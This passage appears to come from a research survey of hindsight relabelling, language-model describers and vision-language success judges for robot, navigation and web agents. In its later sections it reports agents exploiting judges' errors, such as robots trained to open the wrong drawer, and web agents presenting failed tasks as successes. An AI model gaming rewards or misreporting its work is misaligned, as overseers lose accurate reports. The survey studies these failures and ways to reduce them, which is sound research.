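Relabelling whole paths is still used for navigation. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model writes the new instructions.

### Feedback that evaluates the attempt

Recent theory mostly concerns language models, which can already interpret the sentences they receive. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same Bayesian reasoning as ADEL. They train a model to produce a response given an instruction and the comment that the response received. A user can then ask for a response that would earn a comment such as "correct, efficient and compact". Ideally, the trained model maximises the logarithm of the probability of that comment, minus a penalty for moving away from the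 original model. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire had rejected this logarithm as a reward because it is unbounded.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, studied how much easier learning becomes when feedback contains more information. Their agent considers many hypotheses about the problem and discards those the feedback contradicts. They measure difficulty as roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward can still be uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. In their example, the agent must find a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $|S|$ options per step.

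| Feedback | Difficulty grows with | For 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

These large gains don't necessarily extend to outcome descriptions. Every kind of feedback in the table compares the attempt with the right answer, whereas "you went to the bathroom" only describes what the agent did. In the worlds used to prove the lower bound, the partner's sentence gives the agent no more information than a yes or no would.

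The HELiX algorithm acts on the most optimistic hypothesis that the feedback hasn't ruled out, unless all remaining hypotheses agree on a best action, in which case it takes that action. Its regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ in general and as $\sqrt{T}$ under stronger assumptions. The guarantee requires that the agent can tell when feedback contradicts a hypothesis and knows what reward each hypothesis implies. An agent still learning what words mean, like the one in IMAGINE, meets neither requirement. The measure of difficulty also isn't a lower bound. If feedback names the best action but the rewards could be anything, the measure is infinite, yet the agent can solve the problem in one step.

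Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combined a reward with written criticism. When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an agent that learns only from reward needs about 1,000 attempts before it gets any reliable indication of how to improve, but criticism of its failures is useful straight away. They proved, under idealised assumptions, that training a model to predict the criticism teaches it things that a rare reward doesn't. On a set of logic puzzles, this training raised a small language model's success rate from 37% to 88%. The gain in competition mathematics was much smaller, from 53% to 57% on one test. In a related method, where the model learns from its own corrected answers, replacing the criticism with "correct" or "incorrect" made the results worse, so the content of the criticism mattered.

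Guarantees for tasks with many steps are also starting to appear. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) bounds the regret of an agent that never observes its reward and must infer it from reactions that differ from person to person. The bound covers reactions that arrive at the end of a task, and the paper leaves reactions during the task to future work.

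## Pretrained models in the role of the describer

ADEL needed hundreds of thousands of descriptions to learn navigation. Language models can write that many quickly, and so can vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used these models as the partner that describes what happened. ACTRCE's hard-coded teacher and HIGhER's learned generator produced descriptions automatically before then, but each worked only in its own small environment.

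### From recording to training example

The procedure is hindsight relabelling with a model as the describer. The system records an attempt as video or as a log of actions and results. The model writes a caption that describes the outcome as a goal. A filter, often a second query to the same model, rejects captions that don't match the recording. The system then stores the attempt as a success at the captioned goal.

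Suppose a share $a$ of the captions is true, and the filter accepts true captions with probability $t$ and false ones with probability $f$. The share of stored captions that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-a)f}{(1-a)f + a\,t}$$

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) reports that its filter wrongly accepted 9% of failures and wrongly rejected 9% of successes. If 80% of captions were true, such a filter would cut the share of false captions from 20% to 2.4%. This assumes that the describer and the filter err independently. When one model does both jobs, it may well misread the same event twice. If the filter accepted half of the false captions, 12% of the accepted captions would be false.

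### LMA3: a language model as the whole partner

LMA3, an agent built by Colas and colleagues, acts in a text-based kitchen with a fridge, a knife and some vegetables. After each 25-step episode, ChatGPT reads the log and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it completed each one. A second prompt has ChatGPT check the list. After 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT also starts proposing new goals, each broken down into two to four goals that the agent has already mastered.

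In 10,000 episodes, the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, compared with the 192 that IMAGINE's partner could describe. Many must be rewordings of each other, since the model uses synonyms freely. To find out whether the goals covered things people might want, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 test goals, such as slicing a yellow potato, and kept them from the agent. After training, they searched the agent's memory with coded tests and found action sequences that achieved 98% of these goals. The agent had stored some of these sequences under other descriptions, because the model had described something else in the same episode.

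The timing of a caption matters too, because each stored success ends at the step the language model gives. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the agent cuts a potato at step 85, but the sample answer gives step 84. If the language model copied this mistake, the stored sequences would end just before the agent cuts the potato.

LMA3 shows much more about describing than about learning skills. The kitchen is identical in every episode, so the agent can memorise the shortest sequence of actions that achieved each goal.

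### New captions for robot recordings

A robot rarely encounters an identical kitchen twice, so it needs a policy that generalises. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, started with 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot through kitchen tasks. Each recording was labelled with one of 551 standard commands, which often left out useful details. For example, a command to pick up a can might omit that the robot took the leftmost of three.

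Crowd workers described 2,800 of the recordings from their first and last images. The method, DIAL, used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP then chose captions for the remaining recordings from a list of 18,719 sentences written by the workers and the language model GPT-3. A policy learned to imitate the recorded actions when given the captions as instructions.

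| Captions added | Share that were true | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.5% |
| 17,013 (probability at least 0.3) | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| 38,516 (probability at least 0.2) | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| 80,000 (the best one for each recording) | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| 800,000 (the ten best for each recording) | 57.0% | 35.0% |

Each policy had 80 trials, so the difference between 60.0% and 56.3% is only three successes. But adding captions indiscriminately can do harm, since the policy with the most captions did worse than the one with none. Looking at the recording also matters, as success fell to 27.5% when Xiao and colleagues replaced words in the existing instructions with synonyms without using the images.

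As a side effect, the probability threshold favours recordings that one sentence fits much better than the others. The probabilities for all 18,719 sentences add up to 1, so if ten sentences fit a recording equally well, none can score above 0.1 and DIAL discards all ten.

DIAL's recordings came from skilled operators. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes SOAR, a system that instead had five robot arms practise on their own. A vision-language model picks each task from a prepared list before the attempt and afterwards judges whether it succeeded. SOAR trains on the attempts judged successful, using a later image from the same attempt as the goal instead of a caption. This goal is always correct because the robot did reach that state. To follow an instruction, the robot uses an image generator to turn the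 sentence into a picture of the desired result. Average success across ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%.

Zhou and colleagues argue that training a policy on images rather than sentences makes it less vulnerable to mistakes by the model that judges success. If the model mistakes a failed attempt to open a drawer for a success, a policy trained on sentences learns that failure as "open the drawer", while one trained on images learns only how to reach the state in the image. Their comparison gives this argument limited support. On six tasks, data from the same scene raised the image-based policy's success rate from 33% to 58% and the sentence-based policy's from 0% to 32%, so the image-based policy ended higher but gained fewer points.

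When trained on SOAR's data instead of expert demonstrations, DIAL failed completely on both tasks tested. A caption can correctly describe what the robot did in a failed attempt, but a policy trained by imitation still learns to copy those actions.

### Relabelling a robot's failures as it trains

Xu and colleagues caption failures while the robot is still training, so each description can change what the robot tries next, as in IMAGINE. Much of their method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), is designed to produce captions good enough to train on.

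A vision-language model usually describes something when asked what a robot did, even if the arm only drifted about. LfH therefore gives the model a list of the objects in the scene and tells it to answer "Nothing" unless the gripper visibly touched one of them. If the model writes a new instruction, LfH uses a second query to judge all eight attempts in the group against it. A "yes" earns a reward of 1, a "no" earns 0 and an "unsure" earns 0.5. Learning slowed when Xu and colleagues removed the object list or either option to abstain.

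All eight attempts need the same new instruction because the algorithm compares them with each other. An attempt with reward $R_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (A tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) If one of the eight attempts fits the caption, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so the policy shifts towards the successful one. If all eight fit, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing. This is why a bland caption can be useless even when it is true. "Move the arm" would fit every attempt.

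Relabelling increased the amount of usable data. On four sets of simulated tasks, LfH could learn from 70% to 80% of its groups, while the same algorithm without relabelling could learn from only 20% to 40%. A reward model that gave partial credit for progress on the original instruction helped less, because it can't give much credit to a robot working on the wrong object.

In one simulated task, the robot had to close a microwave and at first never succeeded. The captions for its failed attempts included "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open". After 60 training steps with relabelling, it closed the microwave in 60% of attempts, while a robot trained without relabelling still never did. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning about the door and what "open" means made "close" easier to learn.

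As success on this task rose to 94%, the robot stopped going for the mug when told to close the microwave, even though these detours had been rewarded. The rewards for moving the mug applied only under instructions about the mug, so they could help the robot tell the two requests apart. The same process may explain why relabelling also helped on a real arm, which at first often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction. The real-arm result comes from one training run per method, whereas the main simulated results average four.

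The describer adds considerable computation. In simulation, captioning and judging took about 155 seconds per training step on eight high-end processors. A model about an eighth of the size kept most of the benefit.

### Describing whole routes

A description of a route has to cover the whole journey, whereas the result of moving a mug is usually visible in the last image. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* presents Φ-Nav, a method for training agents to follow written directions through simulated houses. During training, the agent sometimes takes its own actions and leaves the route the directions describe. An expert program still gives the correct action at each step, but the directions no longer match what the agent passes.

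After each journey, a vision-language model writes directions for the route the agent actually took. To keep the style close to that of the human-written directions, its prompt includes one expert route with the directions a person wrote for it. The agent then learns to reproduce its own route from the new directions. The total training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{hindsight}}$$

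where the first term teaches the agent the expert's actions and the second teaches it to repeat its own. The weight $\lambda$ is higher when CLIP finds a closer match between the directions and the images. It averages two scores. One compares the full text with the average of all the images, and the other compares landmarks named in the text, such as a mirror or a kitchen counter, with individual images.

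In unfamiliar houses, relabelling raised the success rate of the strongest agent tested from 57.2% to 62.6%. A weaker agent improved from 26.6% to 27.6%. On a second dataset, where directions average about 120 words instead of 32, the strongest agent gained only one percentage point, probably because long directions are harder to write accurately.

The check on the wording has two weaknesses. Neither score depends on the order of the images, so the same directions would get the same weight if the agent had walked the route backwards. The weight also depends on how much there is to see, so accurate directions along a bare corridor would get a low weight. A route past a large mirror to a kitchen counter got 0.53, while one with no distinctive landmarks got 0.22.

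It is also uncertain whether the improvement comes from adjusting the weight for each route. Success was about 59% with a fixed weight of 0.1 or 1.0, and 62.6% with adjusted weights. But the adjusted weights cluster around 0.3, and the paper reports no run with a fixed weight of 0.3.

The choice of describer made a large difference. When a smaller model from the same family wrote the descriptions, the agent's success rate was 58.1%, less than a percentage point higher than without relabelling. On a measure that also penalises detours, the agent did worse than without relabelling (47.3 compared with 49.2).

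### Tasks for web and computer agents

An agent that uses websites needs practice tasks, but someone who invents tasks without exploring a site may ask for things the site doesn't support. In *NNetNav* (2024), a language model explores the site in a browser before any instruction is written. A language model is then prompted to summarise what each action changed on the page, and prompted again to turn those changes into an instruction that the agent could have been following. Each recorded exploration and its instruction then serve as a demonstration. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls its version of this idea reverse task synthesis.

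A task written to describe what an agent has just done should be feasible, but only if the description is accurate. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a test. BREW summarises a failed attempt and has a language model write a task for which the same behaviour would have been correct. The agent then tries the new task from scratch, and a grader checks the result. About half of these attempts pass.

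BREW turns the attempts into written recipes that the agent can look up later, without retraining the agent's model. The same behaviour becomes a warning if the attempt failed and a recommendation if it succeeded.

| Test | No recipes | Recipes without relabelling | Recipes with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks, o3 as planner | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| Computer tasks, GPT-5.2 as planner | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
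| Customer service with tools | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

The recipes for computer tasks came from 20 training tasks, and relabelling added about ten attempts. Kirtania and colleagues don't compare relabelling with giving the agent ten more ordinary tasks, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. Ding's AgentHER instead trains the model itself on its relabelled failures.

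### Imitation and reward

| System | Who or what describes the attempt | What the system does with the result |
|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | A language model | Memorises the shortest action sequence for each goal |
| DIAL | CLIP, choosing from a list | Imitates the recorded actions |
| SOAR | Nobody, because a later image serves as the goal | Imitates the actions that led to the image |
| LfH | A vision-language model | Learns by trial and error, with the model's verdicts as rewards |
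| Φ-Nav | A vision-language model | Imitates its own route |
| BREW | A language model | Writes recipes for later use |

Unlike IMAGINE, none of these systems learns a reward function from its captions. LMA3 and LfH reward captioned goals, but the rewards come from a pretrained model that doesn't change during training. DIAL comes closest to learning a success classifier, because its fine-tuned version of CLIP compares before-and-after images with a sentence, much as Nair and colleagues' robot classifier did. But Xiao and colleagues use the fine-tuned CLIP only to choose captions.

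With imitation, the system doesn't need to judge other attempts against the caption, but the agent has no way to improve on a clumsy attempt. Xu and colleagues adapted an imitation method to one of their simulated test sets, and after 20 training steps it succeeded 1.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning without relabelling reached 22.8%, and LfH reached 29.1%. Imitation probably works better in DIAL and Φ-Nav because both also learn from competent behaviour, supplied by human operators or an expert program.

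### What the describer gets wrong or leaves out

Captions are still wrong often enough to matter. In one of LfH's published examples, a robot told to put a wine bottle in a bowl got the new instruction "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't catch every invented event. Such errors don't necessarily prevent learning, since DIAL improved its policy even though nearly a third of its captions were false. But DIAL learned from recordings of competent movements, which an agent practising alone doesn't have.

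Bland captions are harder to filter out because they are true. LfH's prompt specifies short, generic names, so "akita_black_bowl_1" becomes "bowl". This helps the robot apply what it learns to other bowls, but if there are two bowls on the table, the caption doesn't identify which one the robot moved. Nearly all the complex goals that LMA3's goal generator produced were variations on preparing a meal, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the narrowness of the kitchen world.

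The describer's prompt also largely determines which achievements it mentions. LfH counts only physical contact as interesting, so a robot that learned to hold its camera over a pan without touching anything would get no caption. LMA3's prompt asks for the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" achievements and includes 11 example goals. When Colas and colleagues replaced simple examples with more elaborate ones, such as "use the oven for the second time", the agent collected a more diverse set of goals.

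Such omissions do less harm here than they would in IMAGINE. LMA3 and LfH check separately whether an attempt met a given goal, so they don't treat an unmentioned outcome as a failure. But an outcome that is never described may never become a goal. For example, if the model always writes "put the milk in the fridge" and never mentions the door, the robot may never practise closing it, even if someone cares whether the fridge is left open.

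People's descriptions can correct some of this. DIAL learned from crowd workers' sentences, and a single human-written example raised Φ-Nav's score from 50.6 to 52.7 on the measure that penalises detours. Both methods bring the captions closer to how annotators in general describe things. None of these studies adapted the describer to one person, who might care about the fridge door and not about the milk.

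## Pretrained models as judges of success, and how agents exploit their errors

LMA3, SOAR and LfH all use a pretrained model to judge whether an attempt met a given goal. The model does the same job as IMAGINE's success classifier, but it has already been trained on other people's images, videos and text, so it can be used before anyone has described the agent's own attempts. Its judgments can also serve as the reward, but the agent may then practise whatever the model wrongly accepts.

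### Similarity, yes or no, and progress

The simplest judge measures how well a picture matches a sentence. CLIP, the model DIAL used to choose captions, turns each of them into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this closeness as a reward:

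$$R(s) = \frac{u \cdot v_s}{\|u\|\,\|v_s\|}$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of the sentence and $v_s$ is the embedding of a picture of the state $s$. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a picture of the robot kneeling has (0.8, 0.6) and a picture of it standing has (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for kneeling and 0.6 for standing.

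Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, describing each in one sentence. It learned five of them perfectly, including kneeling and the splits, and managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time. It never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. The humanoid learned poses only when the reward came from the largest public CLIP model. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, training failed until they replaced the plain drawing of the hill with a more realistic one.

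A similarity score has no natural threshold for success. A vision-language model can instead answer a direct question, such as whether the robot in a video opened the drawer. Du and colleagues built such success detectors in 2023, but according to Rocamonde and colleagues, the detectors required extensive fine-tuning. Newer models need less fine-tuning, but they can mistake failures for successes. *VLAW* found this problem in 2026 with a small model that judged robot videos.

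Most robot reward models from 2025 and 2026 score progress instead. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a learned progress score trained policies nearly as well as the true reward, while a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse.

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how far through a successful demonstration each frame comes, so frame 50 of 100 should score 0.5. The demonstrations contained no failures, so they simulated failures by playing part of each video backwards. When the video reverses just after a robot grasps a cup, the robot appears to drop it, and the score should fall. They also paired videos with the instructions for other tasks, for which the score should be zero. An hour of practice with this reward raised a real two-armed robot's average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. But a person still had to tell the robot when it had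 succeeded, because the range of scores varied too much between tasks to set a single cut-off.

RoboReward, the model that Lee and colleagues trained, gives a whole attempt a score from 1 to 5. On 2,831 attempts with scores that people had checked, it was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, by 0.91. Lee and colleagues then used the rewards to train a real arm:

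| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. The model was a usable substitute for a person on the drawer, but a much weaker one on the monkey.

It is hard to score how much progress a failed attempt made, but easy to say that it was worse than a success. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its model on comparisons between attempts as well as on progress, using over a million recordings. With its rewards, a real arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. The paper attributes the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. That score ended the attempt early and reinforced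 the mistake.

### How often judges agree with people

The most detailed comparisons with human judgement concern agents that use websites, computers and phones. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 attempts by web agents, then tested 12 language-model judges on them. At least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. Where two experts labelled the same attempt, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

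Some of the errors were simple oversights. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, the agent stopped after putting the cereal in the cart, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it. In another case, the agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. Coded tests, by contrast, recognised only 56% of real successes, because they rejected answers such as a full sentence about Acadia National Park when the expected answer was only the park's name.

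A judge's two kinds of error need separate measures: the false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful attempts it rejects. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for three judges in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, using 140 attempts labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

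| Judge and underlying model | False positives, in-house | False negatives, in-house | False positives, outside | False negatives, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

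Running the older judges on a stronger model made them accept fewer failures but reject more successes. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier reduced false positives further. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion.

Even an 8% false positive rate can be too high if successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and the Universal Verifier makes errors at the rates in the last two columns. It accepts about seven of the 10 successes and about seven of the 90 failures, so roughly half of the attempts it accepts are failures.

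A judge can also inspect the application itself instead of relying on screenshots. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes such a judge, which had about half the false-positive rate of a vision-language judge (7.7% compared with 15.4% on phone tasks, and 13.9% compared with 27.9% on desktop tasks). It abstained in about a fifth of cases. Inspection should also help judges recognize successes that aren't visible on screen, such as the deletion of an item from a database. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists this lack of visible evidence among the reasons judges miss real successes.

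Recent judges often agree with people much more closely. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a language model and human annotators gave the same verdict on 97% of 100 attempts by phone agents. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT 5.6-Terra agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 separate criteria for computer tasks.

A judge with high overall agreement can still be poor at recognizing convincing failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from failures that agents had presented as successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. Giving the judge the complete task specification didn't help, and judges tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence that the agent had finished. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

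People miss failures too. After the outside annotators had given their verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The annotators then changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful, and judged eight of them failures by their own stricter guidelines.

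### Why training multiplies false positives

All these figures measure a judge's errors on ordinary attempts. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts does more of whatever the judge accepts, including failed attempts.

Suppose a robot is learning to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first it opens the middle drawer in 1% of attempts, another drawer in 2% and no drawer in 97%. The judge gives a reward of 1 whenever any drawer opens, so it is wrong on 2% of attempts.

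Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under this penalty makes each attempt $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 1,000, every accepted attempt becomes 1,000 times as likely relative to a rejected one:

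| Outcome | Verdict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | Success | 1% | 32% |
| Opens another drawer | Success | 2% | 65% |
| Opens nothing | Failure | 97% | 3% |

The same judge is now wrong on 65% of attempts and classifies 97% of them as successes. The robot has also improved at its real task, so a designer who checks only whether the true success rate has risen would miss the judge's errors.

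False negatives do far less damage. Suppose another judge never accepts a failure but rejects half of the real successes. After the same amount of training, the robot would open the middle drawer in 83% of attempts, because the successes the judge accepts are enough to learn from. But if the judge rejects every success at some task, perhaps because the result is invisible, the policy has nothing to learn from.

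The calculation assumes that training only changes how often the robot does things it could already do. In practice, the robot can also learn new ways to get a reward, so the outcome may be worse than calculated.

### Measured cases of exploitation

In the most obvious cases, the reward rises but the robot never succeeds. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model's judgments as the reward. The model often predicted success too early, and its predicted rewards kept rising although the policy never completed the task.

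Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a case that is harder to notice. In simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer while the upper drawer stood partly open. At first it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed and opened the upper drawer further instead. They then trained it with different rewards:

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
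|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own test | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

This was hard to see from Robometer's overall accuracy. Given one success and one failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, this fell to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was much higher because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

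Robometer did score successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, at 0.64 compared with 0.61 on average. To explain why both increased, Luo and colleagues calculated how the probability $p_\beta(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes at the start of training, when the penalty is still strong:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

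An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. That average was only 0.32, so opening either drawer earned an above-average reward from Robometer.

The problem also appeared on a real arm. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2% of 120 trials after training on Robometer's scores in simulation, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's test.

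In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube sat nearby. Training on Robometer's scores raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, training on the same reward eliminated the error. The initial policy chose cubes by position, and Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. A judge can work well in one arrangement and cause serious errors in another.

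A reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts may well be a good guide to average success, but it doesn't reveal which failures will become more common. These results therefore qualify Lee and colleagues' conclusion that such accuracy is a good guide to a reward model's usefulness. They based it on simulations in which accuracy correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the policies trained with the model.

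### What reduces the errors

Designers can use Luo and colleagues' formula for a check before training. They run the initial policy, label its attempts and test whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it competes with. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It predicted correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. However, designers have to know which kinds of failure to look for.

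If the check finds a problem, stopping training early can limit the failures but doesn't solve the problem. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

A stricter threshold helps when the judge is unsure. *VLAW* counted an attempt as successful only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 human-labelled attempts. But a stricter threshold can't remove confident mistakes. Robometer's published training method counts an attempt as successful when the model's probability exceeds 0.6. In a set of drawer attempts that Luo and colleagues examined, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this test, compared with 73% of real successes, so a higher threshold would probably have removed many successes too.

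Another option is to require several judges to agree. Three judges that each make independent errors on 2% of attempts would all be wrong on only eight attempts in a million. Coste and colleagues (2024) similarly used groups of reward models to make training more cautious. But the errors of models that learned from similar data may not be independent. RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures and real successes the same average score, 0.95, and Robometer scored them almost equally, so requiring both to agree would hardly have helped.

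Adding deliberately difficult failures to the training data addresses the error more directly. Lee and colleagues had language models write instructions that a successful video would only partly satisfy or not satisfy at all, and also cut successful videos short. Without these examples, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The examples made almost no difference on attempts recorded during tests of other robots, which already included natural failures.

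The failures used for training have to make the model identify which object the instruction means. Liang and colleagues had also trained Robometer to reject videos paired with the wrong instruction, yet it still accepted the wrong drawer as a success. A video of a different task is probably too easy, because a model can reject it without working out which drawer the instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend examples where the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

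Their own remedy was to remove the misleading evidence from the images that Robometer judges. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position and rendered the images again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed no progress. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the robot never stacked the wrong cube. During training, the method works only in a simulator, and the instruction has to name everything the robot should move.

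### Whether fresh descriptions correct the judge

In LE2 and IMAGINE, the partner's descriptions could correct such errors during training. If the policy starts opening the upper drawer when its goal is the middle one, a partner that describes every outcome mentions only the upper drawer, so the agent records a failure at its goal. These attempts are the difficult failures that Luo and colleagues recommend, and the policy produces them itself, so nobody has to invent them.

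Descriptions also become more useful as the policy exploits the judge's errors more often. In the worked example, describing 100 ordinary attempts would cover about two of the judge's false positives, while describing 100 of the trained policy's attempts would cover about 65.

But in IMAGINE, errors can persist for imagined goals that the partner never describes and for states in the middle of an episode, because neither gets any labels. Even if the agent never pursues an imagined goal, the classifier is corrected on the goals the partner does describe only after every six or so attempts at each one.

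The early experiments provide indirect evidence about whether continued correction matters. The errors of LE2's classifier did little lasting harm while its partner kept describing the agent's attempts, but IMAGINE's agent did well even after its partner had left, which suggests that continued correction mattered little in Playground. Both agents received exact positions, so they were unlikely to confuse two drawers, as a model working from camera images might. AGILE's early false positives also became less common during training, although no partner was describing its agent's attempts.

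Among systems with pretrained models, LfH comes closest to having a partner who keeps describing the robot's latest behaviour. However, Xu and colleagues never retrain the model that describes and judges the attempts, so its descriptions change what the robot practises but don't correct its judgements. To limit the harm from its errors in simulation, they still use the environment's own test to reward success at the original instruction, and they cap how much the relabelled attempts can contribute to each update.

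Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that accurate labels can correct the mistake. They trained a success classifier for the drawer task on labels from the simulator, and a policy trained on the classifier's outputs improved without opening the wrong drawer more often. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would compare a fixed judge with one that receives a partner's new descriptions throughout training.

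The result would also depend on the partner describing the outcomes. "You opened a drawer" would correct nothing, because it is true whichever drawer opened. A vision-language model that can't tell which drawer an instruction means might describe the upper drawer as the middle one and confirm the judge's error. A person would rarely confuse the two, and wouldn't have to describe every attempt. One in ten of the attempts in a training run is 504, about the size of the largest of Luo and colleagues' checks before training.

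## Whether a description tells the agent what the partner wants

If a household robot broke a vase, someone watching would probably say "you broke the vase". IMAGINE's agent keeps every description it hears as a goal, so it would add "break vase" to its goals and practise it like any other. If it practised every goal equally often, it would try to break a vase about 500 times. LE2's agent might try even more often, because it favours goals that are likely to produce rare descriptions, and mishaps are usually rare.

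The success classifier could classify all of these attempts correctly. It learns when a sentence is true, but its training data doesn't indicate whether the partner is glad that it is true.

Colas and colleagues argue that the agent learns which behaviours are interesting because its partner describes only outcomes the partner considers meaningful. This is the best reply to the vase problem. People describing a scene mention what matters to them rather than everything that is true of it, so their descriptions carry some information about what they value.

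In Playground, the designers decided which outcomes the partner could describe. They wrote a list of 192, none of which is a mishap. The default partner mentions every outcome on the list that the agent achieves, so the agent gets no evidence about which of the 192 the partner prefers. A more selective partner would reveal more about its preferences, but the agent would record as failures any successes the partner left out.

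Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that IMAGINE's partner gives the agent no incentive to pursue one goal over another. In their checklist for teachable agents, they also mark IMAGINE as lacking a model of its tutor and the ability to infer what someone means from what they chose to say.

### Inferring a preference from a sentence

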